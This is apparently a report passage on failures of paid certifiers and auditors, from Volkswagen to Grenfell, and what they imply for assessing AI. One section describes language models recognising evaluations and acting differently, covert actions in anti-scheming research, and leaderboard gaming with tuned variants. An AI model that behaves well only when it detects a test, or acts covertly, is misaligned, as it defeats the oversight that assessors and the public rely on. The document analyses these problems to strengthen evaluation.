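TRUSTe also skipped some of the checks it had promised. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, alleged in November 2014 that the company had claimed to recheck every certified site each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. It settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. Claiming to have made a check that never happened is closer to fraud than to an empty test, and an assessor can do either more easily when nobody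 examines its seal closely.

### Volkswagen

American regulators followed their procedure correctly when they tested Volkswagen's diesel cars, running them on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds. Software in the cars recognised this test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on for the test and weakened them on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

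Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had asked them to measure emissions on the road, expecting American diesels to be clean. They put portable instruments in three cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. Both Volkswagens had passed in California's official laboratory.

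The researchers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulators kept testing and found that the update had not solved the problem. The company confessed only when the regulators would not approve its 2016 models. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. The scandal also reduced buyers' trust in other German carmakers.

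Volkswagen's cars would have passed the laboratory test however often it was repeated. The road test worked because the software could not detect it. Regulators also had power over Volkswagen because it could not sell its new models without their approval. An assessor of AI systems who suspects deception usually cannot block sales in this way.

### Special models for public leaderboards

AI developers can also submit a different version of a product for testing than the one they release. LMArena ranks language models by showing visitors two anonymous answers to a question and asking which they prefer. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which took second place. When LMArena added the version the public could download, it came 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but anyone who saw only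 the ranking would have been misled. LMArena said Meta had not followed the site's policy as intended, and it tightened the rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found a more general problem. LMArena let some developers test many variants privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before Llama 4 came out. If 27 variants are equally good but chance shifts each one's score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will score about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the published model would gradually correct this error, but not the advantage a developer gains by choosing the variant that flatters voters most, because voters do prefer its answers, whether or not the answers are any good.

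LMArena disputed several of the paper's figures and said private testing was useful to developers and open to all of them. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. LMArena was by then a $1.7 billion company that sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks.

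An assessor can prevent substitution by recording which model it tested and later checking that the public gets the same one. This check is simple for a model that anyone can download. When a model runs only on the developer's computers, the assessor has to trust the developer or repeat some of the test questions through an ordinary customer account.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently in a test even if nobody planned it. Tests often look artificial, with invented companies, convenient temptations and tidy instructions, and models' training data contains a great deal about AI testing. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

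Recognising a test changes how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that such reasoning made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the models recognising the test. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

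Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 1% of tests, so an assessor would need about 300 test runs, instead of about 30, for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. If the model recognises every test, more runs won't reveal the problem.

Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, the developer of a model that behaves differently when tested may be as deceived as the assessor. That makes the problem harder to punish and gives a dishonest developer an excuse, because a developer can also produce this behaviour deliberately by training a model to do well on safety tests. A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, if it treats an obviously staged scenario as a game in which breaking the rules does no harm.

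The best response so far from an outside assessor was Apollo Research's decision not to make a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo tested early versions of the model in January 2026 and saw no flagrant misbehaviour. But according to Anthropic's system card, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. An assessor worried about being invited back might have reported the same result as a pass.

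The AI equivalent of West Virginia's road test is to examine what a model does in real work, using records the developer already keeps, if the developer will share them.

### Statistical signs of false reports

Invented results are easier to catch than deception by a company or a model, because data is hard to make up convincingly and people who fake reports are usually trying to avoid work.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check next |
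|---|---|---|
| The same text for many clients | A shared template | The parts that the auditor must write afresh for each client |
| No exceptions ever found | Careful clients, or events that are rare | How often other auditors find exceptions at similar companies |
| Results bunched just inside a limit | Companies spend only as much as they must to comply | An independent repeat of some measurements |

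Repeated text is the strongest evidence of a common source when it includes mistakes or when it changes in every report at once. DeepDelver found that one standard sentence lacked the word "The" until early August 2025 and included it in later reports. Auditors writing their own reports would be unlikely to make the same correction at the same time. A single template would explain it, but using one is not necessarily dishonest.

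Peer reviewers who compare five of a firm's reports will quickly expose a firm that copies all of them, but will have more trouble catching one that copies only some. If a firm fakes 30% of its reports from one template, a random sample of five has only a 47% chance of including the two or more fakes needed to find a match. A computer can compare every report the firm has signed, which would be easy if auditors had to file them in one place.

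Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* argues that reports of zero incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations should invite scrutiny. If each of 259 companies had a 2% chance of a reportable security incident during its audit period, the chance that none had one would be about 0.5%. If each had a 10% chance of changing its key staff, the chance that none did would be about one in 700 billion. An auditor could define a "significant" change very narrowly, so this figure doesn't prove fraud, but it justifies examining the audit files.

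An investigator can detect bunching by comparing the number of results just inside a limit with the number just outside it. Among 200 honest readings very close to a pollution limit, roughly 100 should fall on each side. If 170 were just inside, either the factories controlled their emissions very precisely or somebody adjusted the readings, as auditors in Gujarat did before the experiment there changed their incentives. For AI, bunching would appear just below the score at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

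There have been too few assessments of frontier AI for most of these comparisons. An honest assessor that finds a serious problem in 20% of its assessments still has an 11% chance of finding none in its first ten. But one AI evaluation can involve thousands of test runs, and the raw logs of real runs should differ in timing, wording and errors. Publishing the logs, or at least showing them to a second assessor, would make results much harder to fabricate.

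Such checks would not have caught Volkswagen, since the laboratory's readings were genuine. They looked wrong only beside readings from the road.

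## Failures of private certification in food, medical devices, dams and aircraft

When a certified product kills people, investigators can often obtain the assessor's contracts, emails and working papers. Outsiders seldom see such documents in AI, so disasters in older industries show most clearly how an assessor comes to approve something dangerous. The assessors below range from a food auditor on a job worth about $1,000 to Boeing engineers who approved aircraft designs on behalf of the US government.

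### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America sold peanuts and peanut paste to other food companies. Customers such as Kellogg required audits of its factories, and Peanut Corporation paid for them, a Kellogg spokeswoman said in a news report quoted by the trade blog Perishable Pundit. AIB International, formerly the American Institute of Baking, rated the company's Georgia factory "superior" in 2007 and 2008. It gave the Texas factory the same rating, according to Supermarket News.

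Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around* describes AIB's audit as a standard review of manufacturing practice that cost about $1,000, which can hardly have paid for more than a day or two of one person's time. Such audits were supposed to cover the supplier's own tests for bacteria, but after the outbreak Kellogg was still trying to find out whether AIB had looked at them. Some of those tests had found salmonella. The supplier's president, Stewart Parnell, knew there were problems but did not tell his customers or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the positive results.

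Salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America sickened at least 691 people in 2008 and 2009, and nine died. A federal judge sentenced Stewart Parnell, the company's chief executive, to 28 years in prison in 2015. Prosecutors did not charge AIB International, the private auditor that had rated the company's Georgia plant "superior".

*Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (CIDRAP News, 2009) reports that Nestlé sent its own auditors to Peanut Corporation in 2002 and 2006 and rejected it as a supplier. Bart Stupak, the congressman who led the inquiry, blamed an "obvious and inherent conflict of interest" at AIB (Medical Xpress, 2009). The comparison with Nestlé supports him, though Nestlé's audits took place in earlier years and the factories may have changed.

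AIB's president replied that other auditors had also given the Georgia factory glowing reports in 2008, according to Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009). This partly defends AIB, but it suggests that other private auditors missed the factory's problems too. He also said that the e-mails between AIB's auditor and the factory, which Stupak's committee had published, were only about arranging the next yearly audit, but arranging an audit with a factory gives it time to clean up.

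### Jensen Farms

Jensen Farms, a Colorado cantaloupe grower, hired Primus Labs to audit its packing shed, and Primus subcontracted the job to Bio Food Safety. On 25 July 2011, Bio Food Safety's auditor gave the shed 96 points out of 100, again rating it "superior". The first reported illness came days later, according to Marler's *The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak*, an account by a lawyer who represents food poisoning victims. Meat+Poultry reported that melons contaminated with Listeria bacteria made 146 people ill and killed 30 of them.

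FDA inspectors later found Listeria in 13 samples from the shed's equipment and melons. They also found dirty pools of water, machines that were hard to clean, and no disinfectant in the washing water. The auditor could have seen most of this, and he did record several major and minor faults. But according to Just Food, Bio Food Safety said it took off points only when a farm broke FDA regulations, not when it ignored the agency's guidance.

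A score that adds up points can also give a fatal fault no more weight than a few trivial ones. Suppose a farm loses 4 points out of 100 for untreated washing water and 1 point for each broken light bulb. A farm that spreads bacteria over its whole harvest through untreated water, but does everything else perfectly, scores 96. A farm whose only faults are four broken bulbs gets the same score, and a buyer who sees only the total cannot tell the two apart.

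The farm had also bought a used machine partly on a private auditor's advice, and the FDA later named the machine as a probable factor in the outbreak (CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012)). An auditor who criticises a machine that their own firm recommended must admit the firm was wrong.

A representative of an auditing company told congressional investigators that audits are not intended to help clients improve food safety, according to AP's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012). This makes some sense, because an auditor who coaches a client loses detachment. But shops relied on these audits to judge whether food was safe. NC State's *Experts* adds that the buyers who request an audit may lack the background to understand it.

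Food Safety News' *Congressional Probe Finds Many to Blame for Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak* describes the grower, distributor, auditor and subcontractor as each blaming the next. The two brothers who owned the farm pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received probation. The FDA did not regulate third-party auditors at the time, as Gaffney noted in *Congress Slams Third-party Food Facility Audits* (2012), so the agency had no auditing licence to revoke.

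### Why buyers accept cheap audits

*Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) traces lenient food audits to the same conflict of interest as in credit ratings, where the company under review also pays for the review. Buyers can have good reason to want strict audits. Kellogg, for example, lost tens of millions of dollars recalling products that contained Peanut Corporation's ingredients. But buyers put up with lenient audits because a supplier has many customers, and all of them benefit if one pays for a better audit. Suppose a thorough audit costs $10,000 and saves each of 20 buyers $2,000 in expected losses. It is worth $40,000 to them together, yet none would pay for it alone. Nestlé was unusual in paying for a thorough audit itself.

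Congress had already passed the Food Safety Modernization Act in January 2011. The Act created a programme in which the FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which accredit certifiers of foreign food producers. Importers can use the certificates to get food into the country faster, and the FDA can require them for risky products. Certifiers must visit unannounced and notify the FDA if they find a serious danger to public health. An individual auditor generally cannot return to the same producer within 13 months.

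These rules deal with several of the faults in the two outbreaks. But the producer still pays the certifier, as *The Battle between Public and Private Food Safety Standards* points out in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The programme also covers only foreign producers, so it would not have applied to the peanut factory in Georgia or the melon farm in Colorado. In *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence*, Lytton has since proposed that courts hold food auditors liable for negligence.

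### Kosher certification

Certifiers can be reliable even when the companies they certify pay them. In *Kosher* (2013), Lytton describes an American system in which food companies pay private agencies to certify that their products comply with Jewish dietary law, and he considers it a success.

Kosher certification was unreliable at first. In 1925, New York City officials estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not kosher. Slaughterhouses and butchers paid many of the supervisors who were supposed to watch them, and rival rabbis undercut one another. Shoppers could not detect the fraud themselves, because non-kosher beef looks and tastes the same and does not make people ill.

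Large agencies such as the Orthodox Union gradually changed this, at least for factory-made food. The company pays the agency, and the agency pays the inspector, so a factory manager cannot threaten the inspector's wages. Each agency has its own symbol on the package, so shoppers know which one to blame for a mistake. Only a small minority of the people who buy kosher products keep strictly kosher, but these buyers pay close attention and news of a lapse spreads quickly in their communities. An agency's certification loses most of its value if they stop trusting it.

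Kosher certification agencies also depend on one another. If one certifies a biscuit containing a flavouring that another certified, a mistake about the flavouring makes the biscuit non-kosher too. The first agency therefore has a reason to check how carefully its rival works, and it can refuse to accept the rival's certificates. Unlike shoppers, rival agencies have the skill to judge one another's work, and they are close enough to hear about lapses early.

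Kosher certification still fails at times. In 2006, customers in Monsey, a New York town with a large Orthodox community, learned that a trusted butcher supervised by a respected rabbi had been selling non-kosher chicken as kosher. There is little systematic measurement of how much food is falsely labeled kosher today. Lytton argues largely from how the agencies work and how rare known scandals are, which is weaker evidence than a new version of the 1925 estimate would be.

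### PIP breast implants

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval from a notified body, a private certifier designated by an EU state, to sell a breast implant. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Women in dozens of countries received these implants, many of which leaked or ruptured.

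TÜV Rheinland approved production at the breast implant maker PIP until the company closed in 2010. It inspected how PIP made the implants and has maintained that checking the implants themselves was not its job, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff used the warnings to hide the industrial silicone.

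TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's breast implants, said in 2018 that "the fraud committed by PIP was undetectable" (Medical Xpress (2018)). That may be nearly true for an inspector who visits by appointment and reads the documents she is given. But in February 2021 an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an obvious mismatch between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the court awarded €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women.

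An inspector can do the check the judges had in mind in a few minutes, without cutting open any implants, by comparing the company's gel purchases with its sales. Suppose each implant needs 300 grams of gel and the company's invoices show that it bought three tonnes in a year, enough for 10,000 implants. If it sold 50,000, at least 40,000 of them contain something else.

French courts took years to reach a consistent view of TÜV Rheinland's liability in the PIP breast implant case. A court found the company liable in 2013, but an appeals court cleared it in 2015, and hundreds of women had to repay their damages. France's highest court overturned the 2015 ruling in October 2018, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). Appeals courts then reached very different decisions in 2021, and the highest court considered the matter again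 in May 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

In two rulings in 2024, 14 years after PIP closed, the highest court held that a certifier can be liable if it failed to make unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts of the case, that could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). But in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice had found that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless there were warning signs. The EU has since made surprise visits compulsory.

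### The Brumadinho dam

Investigators in Brazil allege that engineers at TÜV SÜD, a separate company from TÜV Rheinland, saw that a dam was unsafe and certified it anyway.

Brazil requires the owner of a mining dam to submit a stability declaration twice a year, signed by a specialist auditor. Without one, the owner must stop operating the dam. Vale, a Brazilian mining company, chose and paid a local TÜV SÜD subsidiary to assess a dam near Brumadinho that held back millions of cubic metres of wet mining waste. The subsidiary declared the dam stable in June and September 2018. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children, as Brazilian officials do.

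Engineers express a dam's stability as a safety factor:

safety factor = forces holding the dam in place ÷ forces pushing it towards collapse

A dam with a safety factor of 1 is on the point of failing. In 2018 the subsidiary calculated a factor of 1.09 for conditions in which water cannot drain from the waste fast enough and the waste may start to flow like a liquid. The usual minimum is 1.3, according to the *Relatório Final* of CGU, Brazil's federal comptroller. At 1.09, the dam will fail if the waste is 9% weaker than the engineers estimated, whereas at 1.3 the waste would have to be more than 20% weaker.

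CGU accepted that Brazil's technical standard at the time let the auditor decide what minimum to apply in this case. The subsidiary chose 1.05 and cited an academic article in support, but a geologist testified that the article sets no minimum. An engineer from Potamos, a consultancy that had worked on the same dam, testified that his counterpart at the subsidiary had told him he had to lower the figure or the dam would not pass. CGU concluded that this was fraud and not an error of judgement.

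The subsidiary's e-mails help explain why its engineers might have done this. Vale had replaced the previous auditor shortly before the June declaration and was also buying other services from the subsidiary. One employee described Vale's use of another contract as "blackmail". A second asked whether Vale would bring in another company every time a dam failed an assessment, until it got a favourable result. According to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), staff warned in documents from May 2018 that TÜV SÜD might lose Vale's business if it refused the certificate.

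TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and says the declarations complied with Brazilian law. It points out that officials inspected the dam in November 2018 without finding safety problems. The subsidiary also argued that its figure was lower than those of earlier auditors because it had used more cautious assumptions. CGU agreed about the assumptions, but replied that such a low figure should have made the engineers more careful. Another defence is that the subsidiary gave Vale 17 safety recommendations, many of which Vale ignored. This is the weakest defence, because Vale had much less reason to follow the recommendations once it had its declaration.

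The cause of the collapse is still disputed, and CGU deliberately left the question open. A study for Brazilian prosecutors concluded that drilling that day, supervised by the TÜV SÜD subsidiary, triggered the collapse (WirtschaftsWoche's *Staudamm-Bruch in Brasilien*). An earlier panel, commissioned by Vale's lawyers, blamed slow deformation and heavy rain. Whether a refusal to certify the dam would have saved lives is also uncertain. The subsidiary argued that a refusal would have closed the dam but not emptied the area below. Lawyers for the victims reply that people would not have gone to work at the mine, according to dpa's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*.

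The regulator was poorly placed to catch a false declaration. It used the declarations to decide which dams to inspect first, so a favourable one made an inspection less likely. Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, had also found that a lack of money limited the regulator's work.

The auditor's punishment has so far been slight. CGU's investigators proposed a fine of R$22.7 million, but the agency's lawyers found no proof that the German company had taken part and based the fine only on the Brazilian subsidiary's revenue. Mercado&Consumo reported that this reduced the fine to R$18,000, although CGU sent the calculation back for review in 2023. Vale was fined R$86 million for withholding information about the dam, and Brasil de Fato reports that a higher court upheld that fine.

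Criminal hearings over the Brumadinho dam collapse began in Brazil on 23 February 2026, with 76 sessions planned until May 2027 (Diario de Pernambuco, *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho*, 2026). In June, the Superior Court of Justice considered requests that could void the case (Costa, *Brumadinho*, 2026). In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two towns are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. The court there began hearing engineers on 2 December 2026 and is not expected to rule before 2027 (Último Segundo, *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho*, 2026).

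A technical expert will advise the Munich judges on whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough. A German criminal investigation may run out of time under a ten-year limit, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). The claimants need to connect the decision to certify the dam to Germany, but two Brazilian engineers have contradicted them on this central point, according to Peters' *Die 600-Millionen-Euro-Klage gegen den TÜV*. One told the court that he had not discussed technical questions with his German colleague.

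### The Boeing 737 MAX

An American manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has delegated much of the checking for decades, and since 2009 it has allowed a unit of Boeing employees to approve parts of Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing selected these employees, paid them and decided their promotions. In ISO/IEC terms this is a first-party check, though it carried the FAA's approval.

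The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' instruction, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more control over the tail. The FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not know about this change, and the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

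A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, with a result he considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 people to oversee some 1,500 representatives.

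Commercial flying nonetheless became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation. The agency's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Delegation was also not the only cause of the 737 MAX failure. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's own officials about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion.

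Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had broken that agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The government then agreed to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in payments and investments. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, although he doubted that this was in the public interest.

A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced its managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees, but that managers could still do so through pay and layoff rankings. The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years in 2025 and now supervises the company more closely.

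### The cases compared

| Case | Client payment | Limited scope | Announced visits | Pressure on staff | Weak oversight of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut Corporation | Yes | Basic manufacturing practice | Factory helped to arrange them | Not shown | No regulator of auditors |
| Jensen Farms | Yes | FDA guidance left out | Yes | Not shown | No regulator of auditors |
| PIP | Yes | Production process, not the implants | Yes | Not shown | Loose national supervision |
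| Brumadinho | Yes, with other contracts | Auditor chose its own pass mark | Not an issue | Strong, in e-mails | Regulator short of money |
| 737 MAX | Boeing paid the approvers | FAA did not see the full role of MCAS | Not an issue | Reported by 39% in a survey | About 45 people for 1,500 |
| Kosher agencies (contrast) | Yes, but the agency pays inspectors | Ingredients and equipment | Often unannounced | Lower | Rivals and attentive buyers |

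Client payment appears in every row of the table, including the successful case, so client payment alone cannot explain the failures. The other cases are famous because they failed, so they are not evidence of how often certifiers get it right. The table is useful mainly as a list of weaknesses to look for.

### What carries over to AI

Several of these weaknesses could recur in AI with little change, most clearly the movable pass mark at Brumadinho. The customary minimum safety factor of 1.3 was not binding, and the engineers chose a lower one when they needed it. AI developers' safety policies often set less precise limits, such as whether a model gives "significant" help to someone building a weapon. An assessor that defines "significant" after seeing the results can pass almost any model. It could prevent this by writing down the threshold before the test and publishing any later change.

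Boeing made its MCAS software more powerful after early safety work had treated it as a minor function, and people who relied on that work did not hear about the change. A developer may similarly train a model further, or give it new tools, after the assessor has finished. Embedded evaluators can watch for such changes. Unlike Boeing's representatives, they are paid by an outside organisation, though they may still hope for a job with the developer.

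AI assessors could make a check similar to the gel calculation. A developer's computing records show roughly how much training it has done. If the training runs it discloses account for only 60% of that computing, the assessor should ask what the rest was for. The answer may be harmless, such as failed experiments or serving customers, but the developer would have to give one, and a false answer would also have to match the electricity and hardware records.

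Customers of AI developers are also in a similar position to Peanut Corporation's customers. Thousands of companies use the same few models, and each would benefit from a strict assessment that another customer paid for. A bank might test a model for its own purposes, but it has little reason to pay for a search for dangers that would mostly affect other people.

The older industries differed from AI assessment most in having settled standards, which AI assessment mostly lacks. Investigators could distinguish a bad assessment from bad luck because they could show that a dam's safety factor of 1.09 was below the usual minimum and that a melon farm had departed from published guidance.

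Harm in these industries was also easier to trace than harm from AI. Laboratories matched bacteria from patients to bacteria from food, and a dam collapse was obvious. If an AI model helps someone commit fraud or write harmful software, the victim may never learn which model was involved.

This makes kosher certification a relevant comparison, because people who eat mislabelled meat do not notice any harm either. AI assessors could copy the way kosher agencies accept or reject each other's work. For example, an auditor of a developer's safety practices might rely on another assessor's biology tests only if they were good enough. Kosher certification also depends on attentive buyers, who would be harder to reproduce. A kosher agency can lose its most important customers over one lapse, but most people who use an AI model do not know who assessed it.

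Most AI assessments also differ from these certifications in legal force. Vale could not operate its dam without a declaration, and Boeing could not sell an uncertified airliner. A refusal by the assessor would therefore have protected people, but it would also have cost the client a great deal, so the client had a strong reason to apply pressure. Most AI assessments in 2026 are voluntary, and a developer can often release a model whatever the assessor thinks. If governments make release depend on a certificate, an honest assessor will be able to block a release, but developers will also have much more to gain from a lenient one.

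## What accreditation bodies check and what they miss

After the peanut and melon outbreaks, the FDA could not revoke the food auditors' licences because the auditors had none. An accreditation body examines assessors before approving them, re-examines them regularly, and can suspend or withdraw its approval. But accreditation bodies, like assessors, are paid by their clients and have too little time, so they can fail in much the same ways.

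### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a firm wants to certify kettles. It applies to an accreditation body and lists the activities it wants approval for. The accreditation body reads the firm's procedures and staff records, then visits its office, interviews people and looks through a sample of files. It also watches the firm's staff at work with a client, which is called a witnessed audit. The firm has to correct any faults before people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit it.

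ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, limits accreditation to five years before a full reassessment and requires surveillance visits no more than two years apart. It also bars accreditation bodies from selling certification or consultancy. Other standards apply to the assessors they accredit.

| Standard | Who follows it | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Did someone other than the assessment team make the decision? |
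| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems (a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures) | Did the auditor have enough time and knowledge for this client? |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Does the file contain evidence that the product meets the standard? |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Did the technician follow the method with calibrated instruments? |

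### Watching an auditor at work

A witnessed audit, in which the accreditation body watches an auditor at work, tests knowledge fairly well but is much worse at testing effort and honesty. A food auditor who doesn't know that untreated washing water can spread bacteria still won't know it when she is being observed. But an auditor who usually leaves after two hours will stay all day when the accreditation body is there, and a certifier that knows the date can send its best auditor.

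Suppose a certifier carries out 500 audits a year and rushes 30% of them, and the accreditation body watches two. If the auditors behaved as usual, the accreditation body would have a 51% chance of seeing at least one rushed audit. Because the auditors know they are being watched, the chance is probably close to zero.

The accreditation body can learn more from the certifier's files by comparing audits it watched with audits it didn't. If watched audits last eight hours and turn up six faults on average, while unwatched audits of similar clients last three hours and turn up one, the certifier probably behaves differently when it isn't being watched. The comparison has to allow for the fact that the certifier may have picked its most difficult clients for the accreditation body to see.

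### Fees, choice and peer evaluation

Accreditation bodies get most of their income from fees paid by the assessors they accredit, so they lose income when they withdraw an accreditation. In the United States several accreditation bodies compete, and an assessor that finds one too strict can apply to another. EU law has restricted this choice since 2008. Each member state may have only one national accreditation body, which may not seek profit or compete with its counterparts, and assessors must normally use the one in their own country. However, the accreditation body still depends on their fees.

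Mutual recognition between countries depends on peer evaluation. A team from several accreditation bodies visits another body, typically every four years, and if that body passes, the others recognise its accreditations. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over this system in 2026 from two associations, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certifiers. Existing accreditations and marks remain valid during the transition, according to SAC, Singapore's accreditation body.

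Peer evaluators, like rival kosher agencies, have the skill to judge one another's work. But an accreditation body seldom suffers much from a foreign colleague's mistake, and it knows that its colleagues will soon evaluate it too. The merger simplifies the system but doesn't change these incentives.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The cladding panels, which Arconic sold as Reynobond, had a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA). The Building Research Establishment (BRE) had run large fire tests on walls containing the two brands of insulation later found in the tower, Celotex RS5000 and Kingspan K15. UKAS, the United Kingdom's only national accreditation body, had accredited both the BBA and the BRE.

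UKAS's policy was to assess each accredited activity at least once every four years. But the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that UKAS had assessed the BBA's certification of walls and cladding only once between 2008 and 2016. UKAS also planned to watch one of BRE's large fire tests every year from 2011 to 2016 but did so only in 2016, and it rarely made unannounced visits.

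More visits of the same kind might not have helped much. UKAS checked whether the BBA had followed the steps in its contracts with manufacturers, but the contract for Reynobond listed subjects such as "behaviour under fire" without describing what the BBA's staff should do about them, so UKAS could not tell whether they had done it properly. The BBA had no fire-test evidence for panels folded into cassettes, the form used on Grenfell Tower. Arconic knew from its own tests that cassettes burned far more dangerously than flat, riveted panels, but had not told the BBA. In 2008 the BBA also certified a fire rating for K15 for which no test data existed.

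After the fire, UKAS knew which certificate to examine, and someone had written to it with serious allegations about the BBA. Its assessors visited the BBA twice in the summer of 2017. They reported that appropriate test data supported the Reynobond certificate, but they failed to notice that the data covered only riveted panels. The BBA was already making the two corrections to the certificate that they demanded on the first visit, one of which was to the manufacturer's name.

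The lead assessor on these visits had left the BBA in 2012, five years earlier, and UKAS's policy required a gap of only two. But he was reviewing the BBA's work since 2008, including years when he had been certifying similar products there himself. The Inquiry called the choice unwise. A cooling-off period based only on the date someone left an employer does not prevent them from reviewing work done while they were there.

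UKAS also gave way to BRE. In October 2020 Kingspan withdrew several of BRE's test reports on K15 because the material tested did not represent the product it was selling. UKAS found out five months later, when a manager noticed an article in the trade press. Its fire-testing specialist then inspected BRE and found weaknesses in its records and internal audits. When BRE objected to his report, UKAS replaced it with a milder version without consulting him, and later withdrew that too. At BRE's next routine assessment, that summer, he made many adverse findings.

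The Inquiry says UKAS "left a great deal to trust" and relied on assessors to report their own failings. For example, the BBA learned in 2014 of a serious misstatement in its K15 certificate and did not tell UKAS. The Inquiry does not attribute any of UKAS's shortcomings to fear of losing fees. It also thought UKAS's powers surprisingly limited. UKAS could only suspend or withdraw accreditation, and because accreditation was voluntary, an assessor could do without it. UKAS normally kept its reasons for withdrawing accreditation confidential, though it has since changed its terms for cases of fraud or danger to people.

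Stricter accreditation might not have kept the cladding off the tower. Manufacturers deceived the certifiers, and official guidance accepted a small-scale fire test for years after the government had reason to know the test was inadequate. UKAS has admitted that its systems needed improvement and says it has changed them.

### The British government's response

The Inquiry recommended that a public regulator should certify construction products itself. The government accepted this only in principle. Under the UK Government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026), private bodies will go on testing and certifying products, but every British body will need a licence from the regulator. The regulator could restrict a body's work or ban it, and will certify a product itself only when it has a specific safety concern.

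BCLP's *The single construction regulator*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the regulator is to stay out of routine testing and certification to limit conflicts of interest. A regulator that certified a dangerous product would have to investigate itself. The Inquiry was more worried about certifiers that depend on manufacturers for their income. Licensing those certifiers does not remove that dependence.

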